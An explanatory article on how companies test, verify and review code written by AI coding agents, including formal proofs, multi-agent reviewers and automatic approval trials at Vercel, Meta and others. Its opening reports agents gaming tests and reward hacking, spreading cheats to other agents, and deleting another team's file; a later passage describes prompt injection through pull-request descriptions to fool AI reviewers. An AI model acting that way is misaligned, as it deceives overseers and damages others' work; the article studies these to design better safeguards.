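*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating broadly, as tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was still using. Only some of the cheating therefore involved tests. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times, so small gaps between models mean little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be chance. For a company choosing a coding agent, the model may matter more than any of the testing methods above.

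The rates won't carry over directly to a company's own work, where agents may have different instructions or fewer chances to cheat. The instructions seem to matter a good deal. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they saw any teammate's work.

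Cheating also spread among agents. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new task with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record.

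Coding agents often work from a shared record like this, because they can search old pull requests for examples. Based on Vaid's evidence, a company that catches an agent cheating should block the merge and also remove the attempt from anything other agents read.

A team should also limit what agents can edit. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes the `/ship` command in Anthropic's Claude Code, which has an agent watch a pull request for up to seven days and work on any checks that fail. When the command commits the engineer's pending changes, it leaves out files that set the rules, including anything in the `.github` folder, where many projects keep their CI configuration. It doesn't leave out ordinary test files. A team that wants to protect them could use branch protection to require a code owner's approval for any edit to an existing test.

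### Passing code that maintainers would reject

Good tests and an honest agent still don't guarantee code that a project would accept. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that gives an agent a real problem from an open-source project, then grades its solution with tests from the project's fix. These tests are hidden from the agent and independent of it, because people wrote them. Even so, METR (2026) found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the solutions that passed.

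Four experienced open-source developers reviewed 296 AI-written contributions for the study, according to The Decoder. Many of their objections were that the code passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem, not that its style was poor. Maintainers also sometimes reject good work, so METR included human-written patches already known to be good in the blind review as a baseline, LeadDev reports. METR's figure of about half accounts for such rejections.

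The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and today's would probably do better. They also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. But the result is good evidence against merging code just because it passed its tests, even when someone else wrote them.

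### Proving a property for every input

Even good tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs. A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes, but there are about 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 38 billion years. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof that covers every input, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step.

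Formal verification used to take too much labor for nearly everyone. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software, so each already had tests that fed it generated data. The researchers turned those tests into formal statements that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB rather than only on the inputs a fuzz test tries. Claude then had to prove each statement about the compiled program.

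A false statement has no valid proof, so trying to prove code correct also exposes bugs. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Some were buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data, and others were logic errors.

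Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, which nobody is going to read. Before the project, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that proofs suit AI models unusually well, because "the proof checker will reject any invalid proof" and the model can try again. The model's failed attempts therefore don't affect the result, and people need to read only the statements being proved, which are far shorter than the proofs.

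The guarantees are narrower than "123 verified libraries" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they apply to 239 entry points, where the fuzz tests feed in data, and to mathematical models of Linux and the RISC-V processor design. The test programs also do only one thing at a time, so the proofs do not cover faults that appear when several parts of a program run at once.

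Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. A week after Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about an x86 program running on Linux (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Leip believes this is the first proof to cover such a program from start to finish. Like Anthropic's proofs, it is about the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

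None of these proofs would have caught the free-shipping error. The agent's function never crashes, so it would satisfy a no-crash property. An agent could also prove that every basket with a subtotal over £50 ships free. That proof would be valid, but the shop would still lose £4.95 on each order the managers had meant to charge for shipping.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 translate part of Anthropic's own software into a formal language. This produced 16 pull requests fixing bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, accept that the bugs were real but object to treating such a run as proof that the code is correct, because a checked proof applies only to the model of the program and the specification it uses. If an agent writes both of these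 as well as the code, the same misreading can appear in all three.

Proof is much stronger where an independent specification already exists. OpenNET reports that in the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, matches the published standard. The shop's shipping policy has no published standard, and the managers may never have written much of it down. Anthropic's security researchers call violations of such implicit rules logic bugs, and say these rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using AI models to look for logic bugs and finds that the simplest worked best.

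### When tests can't keep up

Running more tests on more changes puts more load on CI, and CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) shows the strain. The median team's activity on feature branches, the separate copies of the code where people and agents work before merging, rose 15% in a year, while its activity on the main branch fell 7%. Even the busiest tenth of teams, whose feature-branch activity rose by almost half, merged about as much as before.

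CircleCI (2026) reported in February that the success rate on the main branch was 70.8%, the lowest in over five years. The typical team took 72 minutes to repair a failure, 13% longer than a year earlier. At those rates, a team that merges five changes a day has about 1.5 failures and a broken main branch for an hour and three-quarters each day. The success rate had risen to 76.7% by the second quarter, according to a July update from CircleCI (2026), but was still below the mid-80s of 2023 and 2024.

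CircleCI, which sells CI, blames AI-generated code for the failures, but its overall success rate doesn't separate AI-written changes from human ones. Builds also fail because of server faults and flaky tests, which pass or fail at random. A high success rate isn't necessarily good either. CircleCI presents the top 5% of teams as the ones that have kept up, with main-branch activity up 26%, but Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that their average CI run lasts six seconds, which is too short to test much.

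Teams that test thoroughly often test each change more than once. Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Claude runs the tests before it opens a pull request, and CI runs its own required checks afterwards. The change then joins a merge queue, which repeats the checks with the change applied to the latest main branch. This catches changes that work separately but fail together, such as when one renames a function and another still uses the old name.

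Anthropic has made CI more efficient, but the gains are small compared with the growth in merges. Rojas reports that faster copying of the codebase freed 25% of CI's processor capacity. Daily merges rose about twelvefold from the May average to the September peak.

A company can also run quick tests before the merge and leave slow ones until afterwards, as long as they finish before release. This saves computing time because one run can cover many changes. At 17,000 merges a day, spread evenly, about 350 changes arrive every half hour. If the full set of tests takes half an hour, one run can check all 350. If a single bad change makes that run fail, engineers can find it in about nine more runs by repeatedly splitting the batch in half.

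Batching works only if nearly every change is already sound. If 1% of changes would fail the slow tests, a batch of 350 contains at least one bad change 97% of the time, and usually several, so almost every run fails and finding the bad changes takes much longer. If the rate is 0.1%, about 30% of batches fail. So the quick tests before the merge have to catch nearly all the failures.

Until the slow tests finish, everyone is building on code that may be broken. Agents make this worse because they can write dozens of changes on top of a fault before anyone finds it, and reverting the original change may then break the later ones. Some code also takes effect before any release. For example, engineers may run an internal tool straight from the main branch, and a change to CI's own configuration can alter the next set of tests.

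Testing after the merge allows a more realistic trial. The Claude Code team puts new features behind flags, which are switches that turn a feature on for selected users, and Anthropic's own employees use the features first. They might notice a confusing screen or a wrong charge that no test covers. But tests that run after the merge can't stop a bad merge, so a company that tests this late needs a separate rule that blocks every release, including a canary release to a small share of users, until the tests pass. The script that enforces the rule also needs tests, because it will let the fault through if it treats a failed run as a pass.

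## Using AI agents as reviewers

Companies now use agents to review code as well as to write and test it. The simplest method is to give a model the diff and ask it to find bugs. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried this and got vague suggestions, imaginary syntax errors and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it (*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale*, 2026). Cloudflare and Anthropic now both divide the review among several agents.

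### How a multi-agent reviewer works

Suppose a pull request contains the shop's faulty order page, which lets any logged-in customer read any order. The review system starts several agents at once and gives each a narrow task, such as security, performance or code quality. The agents can open other files as well as the diff. The security agent finds that the shop's other pages check who owns a record and reports that this one doesn't. The code-quality agent warns that the page will crash if the order number is blank.

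Other agents then try to confirm each finding. One agent logs in to a test copy of the shop as a customer, requests another customer's order and gets that customer's address, which confirms the security finding. Another agent finds that the web framework never calls the function with a blank order number, so it discards the warning about that case. In some systems, several verifiers vote on each finding. The system then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them on the pull request.

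Verification matters because most changes are sound. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious bug, and the searching agents flag 40 of those but also 95 of the 950 sound ones. About 70% of the flagged changes would be false alarms, and engineers would soon stop reading the comments. If verifiers discarded 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly discarded 10% of the real bugs, about 36 real bugs and 10 false alarms would remain, so nearly 80% of the flags would be correct. But the system would miss 14 bugs instead of 10, because verifiers can discard real bugs but can't recover those the searching agents didn't flag.

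Using more agents to search for bugs finds more of them but costs more. Cat Wu of Anthropic's Claude Code team, quoted by O'Reilly, says the team plotted the number of agents and the depth of review against recall (the share of bugs found), then chose a setting with "very high recall".

Instructions also affect the amount of noise. Cloudflare tells its security agent what to flag, such as injection flaws and passwords written into the code, and what to ignore, such as theoretical risks that need unlikely conditions. The company found the list of things to ignore especially valuable, but such a list may not suit newer models. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that the team told an audience in July that long lists of prohibitions can worsen the latest models' work.

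### How the Claude Code team reviews a change

Wang and two colleagues described the Claude Code team's process in October 2026. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. The team wants to merge most pull requests with at most one person involved (possibly the author) and without a rise in reverts or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long the change waits for them.

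| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the diff |
| CI | Any failure of a required check blocks the merge |
| Code review | Agents hunt for bugs in parallel, and verifiers vote on each finding |
| Security review | Agents make a separate pass; open findings from either review block the merge |
| Approval | A classifier asks for no person, one person or two |
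| Merge queue | The checks run again on the latest main branch |
| Release | Employees use the change first, then the team releases it gradually and watches for faults |

A second agent that reviews the code starts with a fresh context, so it sees the diff but not any reasoning that led the first agent to a bad design. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, reports that a separate grader with a scoring guide raised Claude's success at generating structured files by up to 10 percentage points, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The 10-point gain is the best result, not the average, and structured files are probably easier to grade than most code.

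At the approval stage, the classifier can let a change through without a person approving it. But *Claude Reviewing Claude*, by the developer paddo (2026), lists billing, the auto-updater and CI files among the parts of the code that always need a person's approval. An agent's approval never counts as a person's, so one engineer and Claude can't approve a change that needs two people.

Review by agents can also fail to finish. One of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. In each round, an agent fixes the reviewer's findings, then the reviewer reads the new code and may find more. If ten fixes introduce two new bugs, the next round has two findings and the one after that probably has none. If every fix introduces a new bug, the rounds could go on forever.

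Old code can also prolong the process, because a large codebase nearly always contains something else to report. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) notes that the team's reviewer was spending most of its effort on code that existed before the change. That effort can be useful. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the March 2026 announcement of the commercial version, describes a review of TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, in which the agents found that an old bug next to the change was silently wiping stored encryption keys. Still, an engineer with a small urgent fix shouldn't have to repair everything around it. A team could put old bugs on a separate list and block the merge only for new ones.

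The Claude Code reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. Further rounds may add little. VirtusLab's *Agent fleet self-reviews* reports that on MCR-Bench, an August 2026 benchmark, models found fewer defects in later rounds than in the first. A final round with no findings is therefore weak evidence that no bugs are left.

The team also tests the reviewer. After an incident, engineers add the pull request that caused it to an evaluation set and check that later changes to the reviewer don't lower its score. A new model has to pass the same evaluation before it can replace the old one. This protects against repeats of known failures, but a reviewer could improve on past incidents without getting better at finding new kinds of bugs.

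Wu told Willison that people reviewed everything at first, and that the team took more than six months to build enough trust to stop. It dropped human review for particular files once the AI reviewer was "catching 100% of the issues there". That 100% can include only issues that somebody knew about. After people stop reading those files, the team will usually learn from an incident that the AI reviewer misses a new kind of issue.

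Checking a sample of approvals can reveal some misses sooner. Clinton reports that people at Anthropic check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards riskier code. New AI reviewers start in shadow mode, where they post comments for a person to approve. The security team also tries to slip malicious changes past them.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% before it introduced its AI reviewer to 54% by March 2026. Clinton attributes the rise to growing confidence in the findings once agents had to write a proof that each one was valid. The figure measures how often reviews produced substantive comments, not how many bugs they found, so it would also rise if the reviewer became noisier or the code got worse.

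Anthropic also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, which suggests that the reviewer isn't very noisy. But this figure doesn't capture bad comments that engineers ignored without marking. Anthropic tunes the commercial product using customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of comments, so that process also misses the opinions of engineers who never rate them.

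According to the announcement, the reviewer found an average of 7.5 issues in pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in those under 50 lines. That is fewer than 7.5 issues per 1,000 lines in the large pull requests and more than 10 in the small ones. The rate may be lower in large pull requests because they contain more routine code. The reviewer may also miss more when it has more to read, which would be a reason to keep agents' pull requests small.

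Clinton's other figure is closer to a detection rate. Anthropic determined that its automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. The checks in place at the time missed all of those bugs, so catching a third of them is a real gain. But the sample leaves out every bug that a human reviewer caught before release, and the AI reviewer might miss many of those. The figure therefore supports adding AI review to human review, but not replacing human review. The figure may also be too high if engineers had used the same incidents to improve the reviewer.

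The Claude Code team's revert figures cover the whole process. From June to September 2026, its merged pull requests more than doubled and the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. If the team had merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 20, then doubling its merges with a 40% lower revert rate would mean 24 reverts out of 2,000 in September. Customers would have faced slightly more bad changes in total, but far fewer per merged change.

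Several things besides review could have lowered the rate. Newer models may have written better code, and engineers may have split work into smaller changes. Counting reverts also misses faults that the team patched or switched off with a flag. Wang and colleagues published the figures in mid-October, so September's merges had had less time than earlier ones to cause problems. Anthropic has an interest in crediting the reviewer, which it sells.

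A company choosing between AI reviewers needs to know each one's detection rate and false-alarm rate, and it can measure both on its own code. It could take 200 old changes that later needed a bug fix and 200 that have run without trouble for six months. Each reviewer would examine all 400, with access only to the code as it stood at the time. Its detection rate would be the share of the known bugs it found. Its false-alarm rate would be roughly the share of the trouble-free changes on which it reported a serious bug. An engineer would have to check those reports, because some of those changes may contain a bug nobody has noticed.

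### Cloudflare's reviewer

Cloudflare has up to seven specialist agents review a change, and a coordinator running on a more capable model judges their findings. The coordinator removes duplicates, drops speculative complaints and reads the source code when it isn't sure. It then follows fixed rules to approve the change or object to it. It approves a change that has only minor suggestions, or a few warnings but no risk to production. If several warnings together suggest a risky pattern, the system withdraws any earlier approval. A single critical finding blocks the merge.

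| | Anthropic's Code Review, March 2026 | Cloudflare's reviewer, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who filters the findings | Verifying agents | One coordinator |
| Typical time | About 20 minutes | 3 minutes 39 seconds |
| Average cost of a review | $15–25 | $1.19 |
| Can it approve a change? | No | Yes |

The costs aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic's is the price customers pay and Cloudflare's is an internal cost. Cloudflare also reviews each pull request 2.7 times on average as engineers push fixes, which brings its cost to about $3.25 per pull request. At $20 a review, a company merging 17,000 changes a day would spend $340,000 a day. Ten minutes of an engineer's time costs about $17 at $100 an hour, so a $20 AI review saves people's time but not necessarily money.

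In the month to 9 April 2026, Cloudflare's system ran 131,246 reviews on 48,095 pull requests and produced 159,103 findings. The total includes repeats, because the system reports an unfixed finding again in each new review. Cloudflare calls the reviewer's accuracy impressive but doesn't give a rate. It also says the security agent had the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%, but in its own breakdown the code-quality agent rated 6,460 of its 74,898 findings critical, or 8.6%.

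Engineers can force an approval by commenting "break glass", but they did so on only 288 pull requests (0.6%). This is weak evidence that they agree with the reviewer, because the rules favour approval and few engineers need the override. Engineers can also reply "won't fix" to a finding, which the system then treats as resolved.

Cloudflare saves money by sorting changes into risk tiers, mostly by size. A change of ten lines or fewer gets the coordinator and one general reviewer, unless it touches a file whose path looks related to security. The shop's order page is a four-line function, so if it were submitted without tests in a file called `orders.py`, a security specialist would probably not review it. Anthropic's announcement describes a real one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a production service.

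The system also strips lock files from the diff before the agents read it. Lock files record the exact version of each dependency, and they can run to thousands of lines, which makes them expensive for a model to read. But if a coding agent moved a package to a vulnerable version by editing only the lock file, the reviewers would not see the change. A company that filters these files needs a dependency scanner to check them.

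Cloudflare doesn't consider its system a replacement for human review. The agents often can't tell why engineers chose a design, and they struggle with bugs that depend on the exact timing of events. They can flag a change to an interface that other programs use, but can't check that engineers have updated all of those programs. Newer models than the ones Cloudflare used in April may reason better about timing, but they would still need access to those programs to check them.

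### Whether separate agents share blind spots

Clinton argues that several narrow agents work better than one with a giant prompt, partly because they "do not share biases and blindspots". The number of bugs that get through depends heavily on how true this is. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of bugs. If their misses are independent, the second also misses 20% of what the first missed, so 4% of all bugs get past both. If they share blindspots and the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 12% get past both.

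| Number of reviewers | Bugs missed if independent | Bugs missed if each further reviewer misses 60% of what is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.6% |

Testing each reviewer alone wouldn't reveal that they miss many of the same bugs. If the first reviewer missed 200 of 1,000 bugs, the second could miss 120 of those 200 and 80 of the other 800. Its overall miss rate would be 20%, the same as that of a reviewer whose misses were independent of the first's. A company has to run both reviewers on the same bugs and count the ones that neither finds.

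Giving agents different tasks and fresh contexts helps. Tech Trenches, a developer's newsletter, describes a coding agent whose code let any user write to any chat by changing an identifier in the request, much the same fault as the one on the shop's order page. Another instance of the same model caught it in review. The model could evidently recognize the fault but had failed to avoid it while writing the code, so a second look with a different task was enough.

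A fresh context can't help if the model doesn't recognise the fault. Paddo replays real changes from a production codebase to test how well models write code. The same model often fails in the same way each time. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, every model from every company failed. These are coding tests, and a model can sometimes catch in review a mistake it would make when writing code. The results are still a good reason to doubt that separate copies of Claude have independent blind spots.

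Paddo also has a log of reviews. After Claude reviews a change, a model from OpenAI, xAI or Google reviews the same diff, and Claude checks the new findings. Between 20 September and 27 October 2026, 51 of these second reviews covered changes Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them the other model found at least one bug Claude accepted as real, and in 29 it found a serious one. In one case OpenAI's and xAI's models each found that a payment timeout could make the program count a refund twice.

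The 29 reviews found 44 serious bugs in only about 10 different changes, and 12 of the reviews were of one large pull request. Some bugs may have been new, because the author had added code between the two reviews. Claude also ran at medium effort. There was no second Claude review for comparison, so the log doesn't show how much of the benefit came from using a different model rather than from reviewing the code twice.

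Claude judged about a quarter of the other models' findings to be wrong. If Claude has a blind spot, it may have rejected some real bugs too. Voting has the same problem, because five copies of one model can all reject a correct finding for the same bad reason. Verification is more reliable when a finding comes with a failing test, because the verifier can run the test instead of relying on its own judgement.

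A better experiment would have Claude review a few hundred changes known to contain bugs. Claude and another company's model would then each get the same amount of time to look for the bugs that the first review missed. If Claude missed 60% of those bugs again and the other model missed 30%, there would be a strong case for paying for both models.

Using several models provides a second opinion only if at least two of them look for the same kind of bug. Cloudflare uses models from different companies, but assigns them mostly by the difficulty of the task. A cheap model reviews the documentation and a stronger one looks for security flaws.

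Attackers can exploit weaknesses that reviewers share. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, such as the description of a pull request. Clinton expects that if an attacker compromises one reviewer, the others will catch the problem. But Cloudflare's specialist reviewers all read the same summary of the pull request, and a trick that fools one copy of a model will probably fool another copy reading the same text. Cloudflare removes markers that could make part of a description look like the system's own instructions, which blocks one method of attack but can't stop a plausible lie written in ordinary English.

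No mix of models would reliably catch the free-shipping mistake, which is in both the code and its test. For the gift-card bug, an agent that searches the codebase can see that gift cards use the same function as discount codes, but it would need access to the shop's data to learn that some old gift-card codes contain spaces.

### Whether people should stop reading code

Some developers have already stopped reading the code that agents write. In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) recommends that everyone do the same, except those working on truly critical code. In this method, a person defines the task and its limits, and agents write the code and produce evidence that it works. An oversight model checks the evidence, and the person questions that model about exceptions and matters of judgement. Bronsdon also recommends a review by a second family of models.

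If people can read only a small part of the code, their time may be better spent on stating the task precisely. The free-shipping mistake, for example, began with a vague instruction.

On the other hand, people often discover that an instruction is vague only when they see how someone has interpreted it. An engineer who read the comment "total before discounts" in the shipping function might ask the managers which total they meant. An oversight model that checked the code against the original five-word instruction would have less reason to flag the ambiguity.

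If people stop reading code, they lose one way of learning how the program works. InfoQ reports that the Claude Code team claims nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. That is probably true of any large program, but each part has usually had at least one person at the company who understood it. If nobody at an online shop reads the changes to its checkout page, the shop will have to rely on agents to explain the page as well as repair it.

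Anthropic's results don't settle the dispute, because code owners still review every change to the core of Claude Code by hand. AI-only review applies to the outer layers, where a mistake presumably does less harm.

The commercial tools have moved towards Bronsdon's position. In March, Anthropic said that its reviewer wouldn't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". Anthropic's training material also advised customers to keep requiring a code owner's approval. Then, on 23 November 2026, the company released Claude Ship, a set of three agents that can review, fix and approve pull requests on GitHub, as TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026) reports. The agents may approve only changes that the team's policy allows, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026). Some companies were already doing something similar, including Intercom, which automatically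 approves 19% of its pull requests.

With Claude Ship, Claude can write a change, review it, fix what it finds and approve the result. VirtusLab cites Osmani's rule that an agent should never approve its own draft. A separate approving agent satisfies that rule, but if both agents run on the same model, the second is more likely to miss a bug that the first wrote without noticing. The team's policy then has to exclude risky changes from automatic approval. A policy that allowed automatic approval for any change under ten lines would have covered the order page change.

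## Deciding which changes a person must approve

The length of a change is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A 12-line database migration that adds an index to a table of 50 million rows can lock the table and take down a whole service, while a 3,000-line change that regenerates the code that calls another service may be harmless. North (2026) gives both examples in *Review is the bottleneck now* to explain why Rewind, which backs up other companies' data, grades changes by potential damage. Companies that let an AI reviewer approve changes need risk tiers like these to decide which changes still go to a person.

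### What raises the risk

Most companies require a person to approve changes to login and permissions, payments, stored data and infrastructure, because a fault there can harm every customer or let an attacker in. While a button in the wrong colour would annoy a few of the online shop's customers, a mistake in the code that charges cards could wrongly take money from thousands of them.

Changes that are hard to undo also belong in a high tier. Suppose the shop starts deleting orders after one year instead of seven. A rollback stops the deletions but doesn't restore the orders already deleted. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to sort agents' actions by impact and reversibility. An agent may take some actions alone, must notify someone about others, and must wait for approval before the rest.

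The size of a change still matters, because nobody can keep track of a huge one. Rewind sends any change over about 10,000 lines to a person, who can at least ask the author to split it. Ona, which sells a platform for coding agents, sets its limit at 1,000 lines (Stark, 2026, *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*).

Some companies also consider who submitted the change. PostHog's *10,000 PRs a month is easy* describes an approving agent whose design took into account how well the engineer knows the part of the product being changed. PyTorch's maintainers, who develop a machine-learning library, plan to limit automatic approval to changes from people who could already approve edits to the same files (PyTorch, 2026).

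Good tests shouldn't lower a change's tier. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes how Customer.io, which makes messaging software, scores complexity and risk before it looks at the tests. Tests give the reviewer more reason to believe that a 500-line change across 15 files works, but they don't reduce how much of the program it affects.

Tiers are better at ranking changes by potential harm than at predicting which ones contain mistakes. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) compared merged agent pull requests from 2025 that later needed a fix with those that didn't. The two groups were nearly identical on four signals visible at the time of the merge. Only the number of commits differed noticeably, and only in comparisons within the same project. To predict faults, a company probably needs a long record of its own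 incidents, which few companies have.

### Who sets the rules, and why they should override the model

Authors shouldn't grade their own changes, because they want to merge quickly. At Ona, software applies six fixed criteria to every change. The engineering platform team owns that software, and the head of product design and engineering must approve any edit to the criteria.

Rewind had an AI model draft its rules by scanning each of the company's repositories and proposing a list of files that a person should always review. Engineers then checked every list, removed what didn't fit and added what the model had missed. The rules are in a file that has its own code owners, so the AI reviewer can't loosen them.

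Fixed rules should override a model's judgement because a model can give different answers to similar changes, and an attacker can mislead it with text placed in a change. A rule about file names gives the same answer every time, and an engineer can read the rule to see why. At Rewind, AI reviewers report what they find, and a short piece of ordinary, tested code makes the decision. That code never approves a change to authentication, secrets, encryption or the approval rules themselves, however favourable the AI's findings. GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review* similarly proposes setting a minimum risk level for changes to certain parts of the code.

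Rules also miss some risky changes. PostHog sends a person any change that contains a listed word, such as "security". The shop's faulty order page contains no such word, and `orders.py` might not be on anyone's list of protected files. A model could still flag the change because the page displays customers' addresses. The safest combination sends a change to a person whenever either the rules or the model flags it.

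Engineers also adapt to a company's approval rules. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) reports that engineers at Assembled, which makes customer-support software, began writing better descriptions, attaching evidence of testing and splitting large changes into smaller ones so that their work would qualify for automatic approval. Most of this is welcome, but splitting can hide risk. An agent could rewrite a checkout page in five small changes, each harmless enough by itself to be approved automatically, and no one would review the whole rewrite. A company could prevent this by grading the risk of all the changes from one task together.

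### Vercel's experiment

Vercel, which hosts web applications and sells an AI review agent, has published one of the most detailed trials of automatic approval. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes the codebase for the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards. The codebase receives more than 400 pull requests a week, and a person used to have to approve every one.

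At Vercel, changes waited an average of 29 hours from being ready for review to being merged. Reviewers approved about half of them without writing a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. The company concluded that most of these reviews weren't catching anything.

The company built a classifier on Google's Gemini model. It reads each change's diff, title and description and labels the change high-risk or low-risk. High-risk changes affect authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure. Low-risk changes include styling, documentation, tests, refactoring and features that are still switched off. The model must quote lines from the diff before it chooses a label, so that the label depends on the code and not just the title. Two fixed rules override the model's label: a change to 100 or more files is high-risk, and a change to files with a code owner needs a person's approval.

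The classifier labels a change low-risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the diff, so it can overlook a danger that comes from something missing, like the order page's permission check. Treating all changes to tests as low-risk is also questionable, because an edit to an existing test may weaken it.

Vercel introduced the system in three phases:

1. **Silent classification.** The classifier labelled every change, but the labels had no effect. Engineers spent about three weeks adjusting its instructions until it was accurate enough.
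2. **Visible labels.** Vercel's agent posted each label with its reasons, and engineers could click a link to dispute it.
3. **Enforcement.** The agent approved low-risk changes. High-risk changes still needed a person, and engineers could request a review of anything.

The company decided in advance to end the experiment if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times the baseline of 1.7%), if rollbacks rose above 7.2 a week, or if the team turned against the system.

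Engineers merged 671 low-risk changes without human review and reverted none of them. They chose to have another 513 low-risk changes reviewed and reverted two of those. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9, and rollbacks fell from 2.8 a week to 1.9. One rollback involved an incident caused by a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled that change high-risk, and a person had approved it.

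High-risk changes seem to have got more attention. Reviewers' load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the wait for a first review of large high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9. The share of high-risk reviews that included a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%.

Vercel's headline figure of 58% may be misleading, because the 671 unreviewed changes were 57% of only the low-risk changes in the experiment. They must have been a smaller share of all changes.

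### How much zero reverts can prove

Zero reverts in 671 changes is compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with a true revert rate of up to about 0.6%, as Vercel acknowledges. At that rate, a company that merged 10,000 changes without review would revert about 60 of them.

The comparison with the reviewed changes is weaker still, because the whole experiment had only two reverts, both in the reviewed group. That group had 43% of the changes, so if review made no difference, both reverts would fall there about 19% of the time. The result therefore gives no good reason to think that reviewed changes are worse, and it can't show that the two groups are equal.

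The groups also weren't random, because engineers chose which changes to have reviewed and probably picked the ones they were less sure about. Those changes might have gone wrong more often without review. The reviews may not have been thorough either, since 70% of the voluntary ones contained no comments. A fair test would have randomly selected which low-risk changes got a careful review.

Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody has noticed, such as the order page's missing permission check. A sample this small can easily miss rare disasters too. If one unreviewed change in 2,000 caused a disaster, there would be a 71% chance of seeing none in 671 changes. At that rate, a company that merged 200 unreviewed changes a week would have a disaster about every ten weeks.

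The classifier makes mistakes too. It labels 92% of security changes high-risk and lets the other 8% through as low-risk. The rule about code owners would stop some of those, but only in files that someone has protected. An attacker would try to get a harmful change labelled low-risk, so Vercel understates the danger when it says that a successful attack on the classifier could at worst get one low-risk change approved automatically. Vercel does limit the danger by never automatically approving changes from authors it doesn't trust.

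Vercel uses the redirect incident to argue that the classifier worked and the human reviewer didn't. That is true of this one change, but Vercel doesn't say how many faulty high-risk changes reviewers stopped, so we can't tell whether human review was worth having.

### A much larger trial at Meta

Meta has approved enough changes automatically for rarer problems to appear. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers reverted RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were one fiftieth as common among them.

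A change written by one of Meta's agents normally has to pass three checks. Fixed rules first exclude open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law, and changes from any automated source the company hasn't vetted. A machine-learning model then ranks the change by how likely it is to cause an incident. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the code and must be highly confident that every part of the change is safe. An approved change waits for a set time before it merges, so a person can still reject it.

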